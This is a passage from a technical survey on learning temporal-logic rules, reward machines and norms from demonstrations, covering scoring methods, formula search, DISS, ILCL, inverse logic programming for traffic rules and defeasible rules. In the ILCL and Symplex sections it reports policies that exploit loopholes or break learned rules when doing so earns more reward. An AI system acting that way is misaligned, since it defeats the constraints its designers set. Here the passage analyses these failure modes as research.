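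To plan with this rule, the robot treats each pair (tile, memory state) as a single state. An 8-by-8 grid has 64 tiles, so three memory states give 192 pairs. Tracking the entire past instead would be impractical, since four possible moves give more than a million different sequences in ten steps. Because the rule depends only on the current pair, ordinary planning methods work again.

A reward machine is an automaton that also outputs rewards. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that fetches coffee for an office. The machine starts in a state where reaching the office earns no reward. Picking up the coffee moves it to a second state, where reaching the office earns a reward of 1. Breaking a decoration on the way ends the run without a reward. For the robot on the grid, a reward machine could give 12 points for a yellow tile in the dry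 state and none in the wet state, and deduct half a point for every step in either state.

A reward machine with one state is a Markov reward. With more states, it can give different rewards for the same move after different histories, provided that a finite memory can tell those histories apart. It can't give a reward proportional to the number of times the robot has visited a tile, because that count has no upper limit. The machine's structure also speeds up learning. When the robot enters the office without coffee, Toro Icarte and colleagues have it compute the reward for the same move in each of the machine's other states, so it learns how to reach the office before it has ever found the coffee.

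All this assumes that someone has supplied the predicates, such as "has reached the coffee". In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) infer the predicates along with the machine. If an agent in the same place behaves differently after two different histories, they conclude that the machine is in a different state after each. For example, a robot might head for a yellow tile after one route and a brown tile after another. On a 4-by-4 grid, they recovered a task with a pick-up point, a drop-off point and a danger zone. But they assumed they knew the exact probability of each action after each history, and a handful of demonstrations gives only a rough estimate of these probabilities. The recovered states and predicates also have no names, so a person still has to work out that "label 3" means danger.

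### Scoring a formula against random action

Any set of demonstrations satisfies many formulas, so a learner needs a way to compare them. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues credit a formula when the demonstrators satisfy it much more often than an agent choosing its actions at random would. A demonstrator who repeatedly reaches a yellow tile while avoiding all the lava is probably trying to, because an agent acting at random would rarely do so. The formula "once on the grid" gets little credit because almost any behaviour satisfies it.

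To turn this into a probability, they treat a specification φ as a reward of 1 for trajectories that satisfy it and 0 for the rest, and they apply the maximum-entropy model. Let p be the share of demonstrations that satisfy φ, and q the probability that random action satisfies it. If the model has to match the demonstrators' success rate, then

P(ξ | φ) = P_random(ξ) × p/q, if ξ satisfies φ

P(ξ | φ) = P_random(ξ) × (1 − p)/(1 − q), if it does not

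P_random(ξ) is the probability of getting ξ by random action. It is the same for every formula, so it makes no difference to the comparison. Among n demonstrations, np satisfy the formula and n(1 − p) do not, and multiplying their factors together gives

(p/q)ⁿᵖ × ((1 − p)/(1 − q))ⁿ⁽¹⁻ᵖ⁾ = exp(n × D)

D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

D is the KL divergence between the two success rates. If all formulas are equally probable beforehand, the probability of φ given the demonstrations is proportional to exp(n × D). Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues also set this probability to zero when p is less than q. Without this condition, "touch lava" would score as well as "never touch lava", because swapping successes and failures leaves D unchanged.

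For example, a person who gives five demonstrations might satisfy two candidate rules 90 per cent of the time in the long run. Random action satisfies the stricter rule 10 per cent of the time and the looser one 50 per cent.

| Rule | Random success, q | Demonstrator's success, p | D | Score, exp(5 × D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter rule | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.758 | about 6,560 |
| Looser rule | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.368 | about 6.3 |
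| "True" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The odds favor the stricter rule by about 1,000 to 1, and with ten demonstrations they would favor it by about a million to 1. Fitting every demonstration does not count in favor of the rule "True".

When every demonstration satisfies the rule, the score becomes 1/qⁿ. Scobee and Sastry use the same formula for forbidden states, but they compare the demonstrators with people who pursue a known reward, while this method compares them with random action. The new formula also works when some people break the rule, which makes it better for learning norms, since people do sometimes break them. In the car park, a sixth person who cut across the lawn would have ruled out a ban on the lawn under Scobee and Sastry's method. If the new formula takes their reward-seeking walkers as its baseline, q is just under 0.16 and p is 5/6. The ban is then still about 850 times as likely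 as no rule, down from about 10,800 when all five walkers obeyed it.

The evidence also depends on the map. If there is hardly any lava, random action will usually miss it too, so a demonstrator who carefully avoids it provides little evidence for the lava rule. Teaching the rule requires a map where it would be easy to break.

Overfitting remains a problem, as it was for Scobee and Sastry, because a formula that only lists the demonstrated trajectories would score higher than any sensible rule. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues avoid this by choosing from a fixed list of 930 short formulas about the four colours. In their experiment, they gave the robot the rules to recharge and avoid lava in advance. From five demonstrations, the method identified the drying rule exactly, choosing it over alternatives such as "be wet before entering lava". However, the list already contained the correct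 rule, and a person had chosen colours as the vocabulary.

### Counting violations

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, also compare demonstrators with random action, but they measure how badly each breaks a formula. A yes-or-no test gives the same result for a robot that touches lava once in a hundred steps as for one that never leaves it. Their violation cost is the smallest number of steps one would have to delete from the trajectory to make the formula true, with later steps counting for less. This cost is at most 1 for touching one lava tile and at most 6 for touching six.

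A formula scores well if the demonstrators' violation cost is far below that of random behaviour. Kasenberg and Scheutz treat formula length as a separate objective and keep every formula that no other formula beats on both. They leave the final choice to the designer. Unlike the previous method, theirs does not assign a probability to each formula.

Their smallest experiment shows why a learner should consider what people tried to do as well as what happened. An agent can "try" or "not try" to reach a good state, and trying works only 1 per cent of the time. The demonstrator always tried, and reached the good state once in three ten-step demonstrations. When the score used only the states that occurred, the correct formula, "always good", scored no better than "always false", which nothing can satisfy, and the search returned "always false" in 18 of 20 runs. When the score used the demonstrator's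 actions, the search returned the correct formula in all 20.

The other experiment had a vacuum cleaner with a limited battery. The method never recovered the true rule, which was to keep vacuuming until the room was clean. In every run it returned shorter formulas, including "always, eventually the room is clean". Kasenberg and Scheutz argue that the simplest of these may describe the behaviour better, since they lead to identical trajectories. But the three demonstrations were all the same, so they could not have shown where the rules differ. Scoring by actions took about nine hours in a world with only 77 states.

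### When a good demonstrator fails

Bad luck misleads this formula too. If the wind pushes a careful robot into lava, the run counts as evidence against the lava rule.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, correct this with the same equations for Q and V that McPherson and colleagues use for forbidden states, but they replace the current state with the whole history of the run. The only reward comes at the end of the run, and it is θ if the trajectory satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise. The number θ controls how reliably the demonstrator pursues the goal, and the method adjusts it until the predicted success rate matches the observed one.

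The method limits the number of histories by merging those whose differences don't affect whether the robot will succeed. For the full set of rules on an 8-by-8 grid with ten steps, the resulting diagram has 577 nodes, while a direct table would need 2,560 entries for each memory state of the automaton.

In the test, the robot slipped to the left with probability 1/32 on each move. Six demonstrations came without labels, and one failed because the robot kept slipping and ran out of time to dry off. For each candidate, the table gives the natural logarithm of how many times more likely it makes the demonstrations than "true" does.

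| Candidate rule | Log likelihood relative to "true" |
|---|---|
| Avoid lava | −22 |
| Don't recharge while wet | −10 |
| Avoid lava, and don't recharge while wet | −2 |
| Recharge, and avoid lava | 4 |
| Recharge | 5 |
| Recharge, and don't recharge while wet | 15 |
| All three | 27 |

The full rule scores highest despite the failed run, beating the next best candidate by a factor of about 160,000. The lava rule scores very badly alone, yet adding it to the other two raises the score from 15 to 27, so a learner can't judge each part separately and keep the good ones. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia picked these candidates by hand, so the test covers the scoring but not the search.

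Another test used a single demonstration, in which the robot slipped, corrected its course and still failed. Under the new model, the intended rule was more than three times as likely as "true" or either of two partial rules. The older model ranked the intended rule last, below "true".

### Combining rules with "and"

Suppose the robot learns one rule from one set of demonstrations and another rule elsewhere, and now has to follow both. For yes-or-no rules, the combination is the smaller of the two values:

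(φ₁ and φ₂)(ξ) = min(φ₁(ξ), φ₂(ξ))

This is 1 only if the trajectory satisfies both rules. A machine can check it by running the two automata side by side and accepting only when both accept.

Adding two learned rewards is less reliable. Suppose the robot is wet, and drying off would take eight extra steps at half a point each, or 4 points in total. One reward gives 12 points for recharging, and a second, learned separately, gives a bonus for recharging dry. If the bonus is 5 points, the robot dries off first, and if it is 3 points, it recharges wet. But demonstrations fit a reward and the same reward doubled equally well, so they don't fix the size of the bonus. Each reward can therefore explain its own demonstrations perfectly while their sum produces the wrong behaviour. Yes-or-no rules avoid this problem because their scale hardly matters. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia show that, under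 mild conditions, almost any two numbers could stand for "satisfied" and "not satisfied" without changing the likelihoods.

This makes it easy to add a rule that nobody demonstrated. In *L*LM*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues (2024) give the example of a regulator requiring that a vehicle never speed when children are present. An engineer can join this requirement to the learned rule with "and" without repeating the learning, although the vehicle needs a new plan.

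Joining rules this way has two drawbacks. Some combinations leave no acceptable trajectory, a problem covered in a later section on conflicting norms. Breaking one rule is also as bad as breaking them all. Once a robot has recharged while wet, the combined value is 0 whatever it does next, so it no longer has a reason to stay out of the lava. Kasenberg and Scheutz's violation cost handles this better because each further violation can still add to the total.

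### Aims that come in degrees

One objection to logical rewards is that many human aims are matters of degree. People want to arrive sooner, spend less and disturb the neighbours less, and none of these aims has a natural point at which it is "satisfied".

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues acknowledge that yes-or-no rules can't express "run as fast as possible", but suggest that such aims often follow from a yes-or-no task. In a race where every step carries a 2 per cent chance of losing, a runner who needs ten steps wins 82 per cent of the time, and one who needs twenty wins 67 per cent. A runner who only wants to win will therefore hurry. But this works only if delay is risky. It doesn't capture the preference of someone who wants a quick journey on an empty road. Even on a dangerous road, the strength of the preference for speed depends on the danger, when it should depend on the person.

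Another answer is to keep the logical structure and have it produce numerical rewards. A reward machine can give 12 points for recharging dry, 2 for recharging wet and none for lava. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) assigns "eventually" and "until" graded values that discount later events, and builds reward machines that give exactly those values. A person can still read the machine, but the numbers bring back the problem of scale, and anyone who combines two machines has to decide how many points from one equal a point from the other.

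In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 languages for specifying objectives and proved that reward machines and linear temporal logic can each express tasks that the other cannot. When nothing is random, for example, a temporal formula can only sort fixed plans into good and bad, while a reward machine can rank three plans in order. They suspect that the languages able to express everything the others can are too hard to optimise in general. A practical compromise is to use formulas for the prohibitions and the required order of events, and a separate reward to choose among the trajectories that satisfy them. The robot would then always dry off before recharging, however long that took, and would take the shortest route that allowed it to do so.

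## Searching for formulas and automata that fit the examples

The likelihoods in the previous section score candidate rules but don't generate them. In the drying-rule experiments, researchers wrote a list of 930 formulas or picked seven rules by hand. A learner that has only the demonstrations and the names of the colours must find its own candidates among infinitely many possible rules.

The automaton for the drying rule has three memory states and four kinds of input, so its table has 12 entries, each of which can name any of the three states. Each state can also be accepting or not, so there are 3¹² × 2³, or about 4 million, possible automata of this size. With four memory states there are about 69 billion. Some of these differ only in how their states are numbered, but counting them once reduces the total by only a small factor. The learner also doesn't know in advance how many states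 the rule needs.

A neural reward model has even more possible settings, but training can improve it in small steps because the gradient shows how a slight change in each parameter would affect the likelihood. A formula's operators can't be adjusted gradually, since nothing lies halfway between "always" and "until", and swapping one for the other can make a good rule useless. Scoring each candidate also takes time, because the learner has to work out how someone following that rule would behave.

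### Shortest formulas first

One strategy is to try all the formulas with one symbol, then all those with two, and so on. A SAT solver makes this practical. It takes a set of yes-or-no variables with conditions on them, and either finds values that meet every condition or proves that none exist. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) describes the usual way to put the problem in this form. It treats a formula as a tree with one symbol at each node, so "always not red" has "always" at the top, "not" below it and "red" at the bottom. Some variables record which symbol is at each node and which nodes are below it. Others record whether the part of the formula from each node down is true at each step of each example.

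The conditions relate these variables to one another. A "not" node, for example, must be true exactly when the node below it is false. The top node must be true at the start of every accepted example and false at the start of every rejected one. If the solver proves that no formula with n symbols works, the learner tries n + 1, so the first formula it finds is the shortest.

No known algorithm does this quickly in every case. Fahim and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Bordais, Neider and Roy, whose title states that learning temporal properties is NP-hard. A fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem would also give fast algorithms for thousands of other problems, for which decades of research have found none. SAT solvers are often much faster than the worst case, but only when the formulas and examples are fairly small.

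A more basic problem is that demonstrations include no rejected examples, and without these the shortest formula that fits the examples is "true", which accepts everything. Every method that learns from demonstrations alone needs a substitute for rejected examples.

### Filling in templates

One substitute is to allow only a few common patterns and favor stricter rules. Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, build every rule from three templates: a condition always holds, a subtask is eventually complete, or one subtask comes before another. Learning then means choosing which conditions, subtasks and orderings to include. The templates can't express the drying rule, which applies again every time the robot steps in water.

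Even so, the templates allow about 200 million rules for one task, setting a dinner table with up to eight pieces, if the pieces can form any set of separate ordered chains. The method therefore samples 10,000 rules by a random walk that spends more time on the more probable ones.

Each demonstration that satisfies a rule with k clauses multiplies the rule's score by 2ᵏ. This is the score 1/qⁿ from the previous section, assuming random behaviour satisfies each clause half the time. This shortcut saves the learner from planning under each rule, but the score no longer depends on the map, so avoiding lava counts as much on a map with one lava tile as on a map full of them. A demonstration that breaks a rule only cancels out four that satisfy it, rather than eliminating the rule.

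Six people gave 71 demonstrations of setting the table. They had to keep their hands away from a centrepiece, put out every piece the meal required, and place the large plate before the small one and the small one before the bowl. The true rule was always among the five most probable under one prior over the possible orderings. Under another prior, which favoured longer chains, the most probable rule after all 71 demonstrations also required the fork to go down before the spoon. The task didn't require this, but people did it in 67 of the 71 demonstrations, and the four exceptions were far too few to outweigh them. A method that tolerates occasional violations can therefore mistake a common habit for a rule.

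In simulated navigation tasks with up to five places to visit and five threats to avoid, the true rule often ranked among the top five after 10 demonstrations. The method took about 10 minutes with five demonstrations and 90 minutes with 50. A rival program, TempLogIn, tries all formulas with n clauses before any with n + 1. It took 33 minutes to search up to three clauses and found none of the required behaviour. With limits of five and ten clauses, it was still running after 24 hours. The comparison favours the templates because the researchers built the true rules from them.

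### Cheaper trajectories as rejected examples

In *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) search for formulas without fixed templates. They generate the rejected examples themselves by treating lower-cost routes that nobody took as violations, as in the lawn example. They assume that a demonstration costs at most 1 + δ times as much as the best permitted trajectory. If δ is 0.7, any trajectory that costs less than about 59 per cent of the demonstration's cost must be a violation.

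The search starts with the smallest formulas. An integer program finds a formula of the current size that all the demonstrations satisfy, along with the exact regions of space that its predicates refer to. A planner then looks for a trajectory that satisfies this formula but is more efficient than the true rule could permit. If it finds one, the formula must be too weak, so the trajectory becomes a rejected example and the integer program runs again. When no formula of the current size fits, the size goes up by one. Chou and colleagues prove that this finds the shortest formula that explains the demonstrations, provided that the planner never misses a more efficient trajectory and the language can express the true rule. For complicated robots, they use a faster planner that can miss such trajectories.

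They tested the method on a robot arm with seven joints that prepares a drink. The arm must press the button on a tap, then pick up the cup and carry it upright to a customer. The only examples were two human demonstrations in virtual reality. The first candidate rule let the arm visit the button and the cup in either order. The planner then found more efficient trajectories that went to the cup first or held it at an angle, and the third candidate was the true rule. Each of the three rounds took 30 minutes. The method also correctly ignored a region that both demonstrations had passed through, because passing through it had not made them less efficient.

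In another test, a quadcopter had to visit three regions around a building without hitting it. From one demonstration flight, the method learned a formula that swapped the building with one of the regions, but it learned the correct formula from two.

### Relabelling the path not taken

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, also invent labelled examples, but they do not assume that the demonstrator is close to optimal. Their method, DISS, repeats four steps:

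1. Propose an automaton that fits all the labelled paths so far. At the start there are none. A SAT solver lists the 20 smallest automata that fit, and the algorithm picks one at random, favouring the smaller ones.
2. Predict how someone following this automaton would behave, and look for a point where the demonstration is surprising.
3. Generate a likely path that leaves the demonstration at that point, and give it the opposite label to the one the automaton gives it.
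4. Add this path to the labelled examples and return to step 1.

Surprise is defined as h = −ln P(demonstrations | rule), which is zero when the demonstrations are certain under the rule. The probabilities come from the equations for Q and V in the previous section.

Suppose the robot has just slipped into water, and the proposed automaton only requires it to reach yellow and avoid lava. The robot can go straight to a yellow tile or visit a brown tile first. Both routes are certain to succeed, so the automaton gives them the same value. The predicted probability of the detour is therefore only one half, and the surprise is 0.69. If the direct path broke the rule, its value would fall from 10, the reward for success in the experiments, to 0. The probability of the detour would then rise to 99.995 per cent, and the surprise would nearly vanish. DISS therefore labels the direct path as rejected.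 The smallest automata that reject the direct path and accept the detour include one that requires the robot to dry off before reaching yellow.

There is no gradient with respect to the formula, but there is one with respect to the value of leaving the demonstration. If Q is the value of the demonstrated choice and V is the value of the alternatives at that point, then

h = ln(exp Q + exp V) − Q

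and the derivative of h with respect to V is the probability of taking an alternative, which is one half in this example. Because it is positive, lowering V reduces the surprise. DISS computes these derivatives along the whole demonstration and usually picks a point where changing the value would make a large difference.

Sometimes DISS makes the opposite correction and labels a path as accepted when the automaton rejects it. If a demonstrator walks beside water when the wind might push them in, falling in is probably not a disaster. The gradient is then negative, so DISS labels a path that enters the water as accepted.

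These labels are guesses, and some will be wrong. DISS handles this with simulated annealing, a search method that always accepts an improvement and sometimes accepts a worse candidate, but does so less often as the search goes on. Every ten rounds it returns to one of the best candidates so far. It judges candidates by

U(φ) = size(φ) + θ × h(φ)

where size(φ) is the description length of the automaton and θ sets the weight of the surprise, which was 1 in the experiments. A lower U is better. The first term penalises an automaton that only lists the demonstrated paths, and the second penalises one that accepts everything.

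The researchers tested DISS on an 8-by-8 grid where wind pushed the robot down with a probability of 1/32. In one experiment, the method was given the rules about lava and recharging, along with one unfinished demonstration. It found a probable automaton in fewer than six proposals. In the other, it was given neither rule but had two complete demonstrations. After about 15 proposals, it inferred that touching lava means permanent failure, although the robot touched no lava in either demonstration. In both experiments, it learned that the robot must visit brown between blue and yellow.

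DISS found better automata in fewer rounds than two alternatives, one that listed automata by size and one that randomly chose where to depart from the demonstration. The comparison with the random version is more informative because both used the same kinds of relabelling, so it shows that the gradient helps. Run times differed less; with two demonstrations, DISS took 542 seconds, the random version 764 and the listing method 617. Most of this time went to predicting behaviour under each new automaton, which would take much longer in a larger world.

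The learned automata differed from the true ones mainly in what they allowed after the robot reached a tile where runs effectively ended, and no demonstration on that map could have corrected this. When two actions have the same effect, DISS may also treat one as an alternative to the demonstrated action and wrongly reject a path that is really the same as the demonstration. The paper proposes treating actions as equivalent until some candidate rule gives them different values.

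### A game between a formula and a learner

All the predicates in the DISS experiments were colours, but many rules for robots also need numbers, such as the distance to keep from an obstacle. *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025), short for inverse logic-constraint learning, searches for the formula and its numbers together. It alternates between two steps. The first searches for a formula that all the demonstrations satisfy and that as many of the learner's past trajectories as possible break. The second trains a policy to collect as much reward as it can while obeying the latest formula. If the formula leaves a loophole that yields more reward, the policy is likely to find it, and the trajectories that use it become evidence for a better formula.

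The first player uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of formulas and improves it by selection and random change. The initial population contains simple formulas such as "always, distance to red is above θ", along with random extensions of them. With 10 measurements there are 860 such simple formulas, and with 22 there are 4,004, so the method starts with only some of them. For each formula, an optimiser finds the best values of the thresholds θ. The score is

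fitness = share of the learner's trajectories that break the formula

if every demonstration satisfies the formula, and zero otherwise. A penalty on the number of symbols favours shorter formulas. The best formulas then produce new ones. Two formulas can swap parts, so "always avoid red" and "avoid blue until green" might together produce "avoid red until green". A random change can also replace, remove or insert a symbol.

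The second player converts the formula into an automaton and adds the automaton's memory state to the robot's state. A violation may only become clear at the end of a run, so the method spreads the penalty evenly over all the steps. After four or five rounds, the method returns the formula whose policy best matches the demonstrators' actions.

| Task | True rule | Demonstrations | Change in the transfer test |
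|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | Always avoid red, and avoid blue until reaching green | 20 | Larger area with regions of different number, size and position |
| Navigation 2 | Visit red, green and blue in that order | 20 | Same as Navigation 1 |
| Wiping | Press on the surface between two points, and avoid contact elsewhere | 100 | Wavy surfaces |
| Peg in a shallow hole | Keep the peg against the hole once it tilts past a certain angle, and against the gripper until it is fully in | 100 | Holes tilted by 45 or 90 degrees, instead of 10 at most |

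Cho and colleagues compared ILCL with five other methods. Three of them (ICRL, TCL and MTICL) learn constraints on single states and actions. They have no memory, so they can't represent most of these rules with any amount of data. Option-GAIL and Hier-AIRL imitate the demonstrator by dividing a task into stages, but they don't produce a formula.

ILCL had the lowest violation rate on all four tasks in training. On the first navigation task its rate was 32.5 per cent, which the paper reports as 50.4 per cent lower than that of Hier-AIRL, the next best method. In the transfer tests, the researchers used the rules or rewards already learned to train new policies in unfamiliar surroundings. ILCL again had the lowest rates, and the other methods' rates all exceeded 85.9 per cent, except Hier-AIRL's on wiping. That rate was lower largely because the roller often got stuck at the start, where it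 could break few rules and earn little reward.

On the peg task, however, ILCL itself broke the true rule in 63.3 per cent of the transfer trajectories. Cho and colleagues give two reasons. First, the violation rate counts a whole trajectory as a failure even if the peg loses contact for a single step, and by their measure of severity the violations were slight. Second, the training method enforces the formula through an adjustable penalty, so the policy can still break the rule when doing so earns more reward.

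A further measurement supports the second reason. Among trajectories that obeyed one of the learned formulas, 11.2 per cent broke the true peg rule, so most of the violations seem to come from the policy's failure to follow the formula. The formula itself was a larger problem on the second navigation task, where 18.5 per cent of the trajectories that obeyed it still broke the true rule. The figure was 1.3 per cent for the first navigation task and zero for wiping.

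The researchers also used a learned formula on a real robot arm, which inserted a peg into holes tilted at 90, 60 and −25 degrees after four more hours of training for each angle. They report no violation rates for these trials. In the simulations, every method received the measurements that appear in the true rules, so the experiments don't show whether ILCL could pick out the right measurements from a camera image.

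### Reward machines from expert behaviour

Researchers can also search for a reward machine. If the expert behaves differently in the same place after two different histories, those histories must lead to different memory states. In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) give all such pairs to a SAT solver, which looks for a machine with one state, then two, and so on. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning then fills in the rewards.

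They prove that it is enough to consider histories no longer than the number of places multiplied by the square of the largest number of memory states the machine might have. For a robot that patrols four rooms on a 4-by-4 grid, with four memory states, this limit is 256 steps, but six were enough in practice. The solver found six machines, all of them the true one with its states numbered differently. The solver took less than a second, partly because the researchers treated repeated visits to the same room as one, which cut the number of pairs from 168,341 to 7,264.

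A prohibition was harder to recover. In a simulated block-stacking task, the robot had to build one arrangement and then another without passing through a forbidden one. After a success or a violation, the expert had nothing left to gain or lose, so it moved at random. More than 1,000 machines with four memory states fitted this behaviour. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) defines a reward machine with separate accepting and rejecting states, but the expert's behaviour did not distinguish them. Limiting the search to three memory states gave a single answer, apart from how the states were numbered, but this machine was smaller than the true one.

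The 2026 method by Shehab and colleagues, which also infers the predicates, has to distinguish between many more candidates. On the patrol task, histories of up to nine steps gave 414 million informative pairs, which took up almost 25 gigabytes. The researchers reduced this by choosing to ask about pairs of histories on which the remaining machines are evenly split, with half predicting the same memory state after both histories and half predicting different ones. If the expert behaves differently after the two histories, the half that predicted the same state is ruled out at once.

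This method started with 1,152 candidates on the patrol task. With the larger of two sample sizes, it narrowed them to the 36 correct ones, which differ only in their numbering, in 96.6 per cent of runs. Random questions left an average of 378 candidates. The method needed only 292,000 pairs and took about an hour instead of two. But each question still requires exact action probabilities. A simulated expert can supply these, but a person could only approximate them by repeating the same situation many times.

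### Errors in the recording

Recordings can also be wrong. Suppose the robot visits blue, brown and yellow, but the sensor misses the brown tile. The recording then shows the robot recharging while wet, and a learner that treats it as exact will reject the correct drying rule. Some earlier methods allow for a few wrong labels but assume the recording itself is accurate.

Fahim and colleagues let the learner consider corrections to the recordings. They treat every version of a recording that differs from it in at most k yes-or-no readings as possible. With three steps and three colours there are nine readings, so a limit of one change gives 10 versions, including the original and one that restores the missing brown tile. The learner then looks for a short formula that fits at least one version of each recording, although it may fail on a set share of the recordings. The number of versions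 grows quickly, to 46 with two changes, and a high limit lets the learner correct real violations until they look acceptable.

In one test, the true rule was that whenever a room is hot and occupied, its air conditioner must be on at the next step. The researchers corrupted the example recordings in four different ways. In three of the four cases, their method returned "always, if the air conditioner is on, the room is occupied", which reverses the direction of the rule and leaves out the temperature. An air conditioner that never came on would satisfy this formula but break the true rule whenever the room was hot and occupied. In the fourth case, the method took 73 seconds and returned a long formula that is hard to interpret.

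The method didn't recover the exact rule in any of the six other tests either, though it often came close. In one test, the true rule was that once x₁ happens, x₀ must hold from then on, but the method found only that x₀ must hold whenever x₁ does. The standard method for noisy labels usually returned something much less useful, such as "x₁ is true at the start". But much of the difference came from a hint the researchers gave their own method about which predicates the formula had to contain. When they gave the standard method the same hint, it found the same formula as their method in four of the ten tests, and usually in much less time.

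## Norms with exceptions, conflicts and shared compliance

The rules in the previous sections govern how one robot does one task, but a norm such as "don't take other people's things" covers umbrellas, phones and things nobody has invented yet, so no list of forbidden states can express it. It also has exceptions, since most people would accept someone moving a stranger's bag away from a fire exit. It can conflict with other norms, as when the only way to keep a promise is to borrow a ladder without asking. Members of a group share the norm and follow it partly because they expect one another to.

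### From forbidden moves to rules with variables

A list of forbidden state-action pairs applies only to the map it came from. Recordings of one junction might show that cars never drive north from tile (2, 3), because there is no road in that direction, but the same tile in another town may have a road to its north. A person learns the rule "stay on the road", which they can apply wherever they recognise a road.

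Inductive logic programming (ILP) learns rules of this kind. The learner receives positive examples, which the rules must allow, and negative examples, which they must exclude. It also receives background knowledge, which defines predicates such as "on the road", and a description of the forms a rule may take. It then searches for a short set of rules that classifies all the examples correctly. The rules can contain variables, so one rule about any object X and any owner Y can cover thousands of cases.

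Demonstrations supply no negative examples, so Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Through Logic Constraint Inference*, generate them with Scobee and Sastry's method. Baert (2025), in *Learning Symbolic Representations from Demonstration for Interpretable Agent Behavior*, describes the procedure in full. It repeats three steps:

1. Forbid the state-action pair that an agent unaware of the rules would use most often and that no demonstrator used.
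2. Give the forbidden pairs to an ILP program called ILASP as negative examples, and the demonstrated pairs as positive ones. ILASP returns a set of rules.
3. Forbid every other state-action pair that these rules exclude, and return to step 1.

The third step can turn one forbidden pair into a rule that excludes a large part of the map. In the next round, the method looks for a violation that the rule does not yet cover.

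The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle in which the player moves a pile of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. An agent that didn't know this last rule would put the smallest disk on the middle peg and the next one on top of it. No demonstrator does this, so it provides a negative example. From three disks, the method learned a single rule:

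:- V1 < V2; on(V1,V2).

The symbol ":-" introduces conditions that must never hold together. The disks are numbered from the largest to the smallest, so the line means that no disk may rest on a smaller one. It doesn't refer to pegs or positions, and would work equally well for a tower of ten disks.

The traffic experiments used SUMO, a standard traffic simulator, with small junctions on a 5-by-5 grid. At a junction with traffic lights, the method learned 13 rules. Nine kept cars on the road, and four made them stop at red lights. Each direction needed its own red-light rule because the vocabulary had no predicate for "the light facing this car is red". At a junction without lights, the method learned seven rules, including one that made cars give way to traffic from the right and another that was "never go west". The "never go west" rule was correct in the simulation, where all the roads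 were one-way, but would make no sense in another town. Anyone who read the list could see that and delete the rule.

Baert then gave the rules to agents that learned to drive by trial and error, and compared these agents with others that had only the list of forbidden pairs from step 1 or no rules. The table shows how often an agent broke at least one traffic rule.

| Agent's prior knowledge | Traffic lights, in training | Traffic lights, after training | Priority to the right, in training | Priority to the right, after training |
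|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 3.6% | 13% | 0.43% |
| List of forbidden pairs | 25% | 1.1% | 9% | 0.36% |
| Learned rules | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The list and the rules came from the same number of rounds, so the difference is due to generalisation. The rules also transferred to a larger road layout that combined both junctions, after a person updated the definitions of predicates such as "on the road". Agents with no rules committed violations 22 per cent of the time in training. Those with rules from the traffic-light junction alone did so 1.8 per cent of the time, and those with both sets never did.

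The method saves no time overall, because ILASP takes longer to find the rules than the agents save in training. It also assumes that no demonstrator breaks a rule, and it needs varied demonstrations. Baert points out that if the light was green in every recording, the method could conclude that cars must never be in front of a red light, when the real rule is that they must stop there.

### A pothole on the only road

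Rules like these have no exceptions unless someone writes them in. Deane and Ray (2025), in *Symplex*, show the problem with a system that also combines ILP with trial and error in SUMO. The system learned that a car must stay on the road and must not enter a junction on a red light. They then moved it to a 10-by-10 grid with a pothole on the road to the goal. The car could only get round the pothole by leaving the road briefly, as the new demonstrators did. If "stay on the road" allows no exceptions, the car cannot reach the goal.

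Logicians call a rule defeasible if it applies by default but other considerations can override it. Symplex makes its rules defeasible by turning each one into a penalty, with larger penalties for newer rules. The rule about potholes came later than the rule about staying on the road, so its penalty is larger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reaching the goal earns 20 points, each step off the road subtracts 3 and driving into the pothole subtracts 25. The car goes round the pothole, because doing so with two steps off the road scores 14, while stopping in front of it scores 0 and driving through it scores −5.

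With these penalties, however, the car will also leave the road for other reasons. If each step of driving loses the car one point, it will cut across two tiles of someone's garden whenever this saves more than six steps. Most people who would accept a detour round a pothole would not accept that. They think the pothole justifies leaving the road, but the car will leave it for any large enough gain. The written rule still describes every off-road move as invalid, so a reader would have to know the penalties and the reward to predict when the car will break it.

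Ranking rules by age can also put them in the wrong order of importance. If the car learned to avoid pedestrians first and potholes second, it would be penalized more for hitting a pothole than for hitting a pedestrian.

The alternative is to write the exception into the rule, as in "stay on the road unless a pothole blocks it". Symplex also allows this, since a person can reject a proposed rule and direct the ILP program towards predicates that might express the exception. The garden then stays off limits, but a car with this rule would stop at a fallen tree until someone added trees to the exception. A penalty for breaking the rule handles unforeseen obstacles but also permits unwanted shortcuts. Deane and Ray demonstrate only the pothole scenario and give no violation rates, so there is no evidence yet of how often either problem would arise.

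Their pothole rule also shows that readers need predicate definitions to understand a rule. As printed, it makes an action invalid if the car is at a place where "beforePothole" holds for some direction D and the car does not go in direction D. This makes sense if D is the way around the pothole, but if D is the direction of the pothole, the rule requires the car to drive into it. The paper does not define the predicate, and its name fits both readings.

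### Weighing norms against each other

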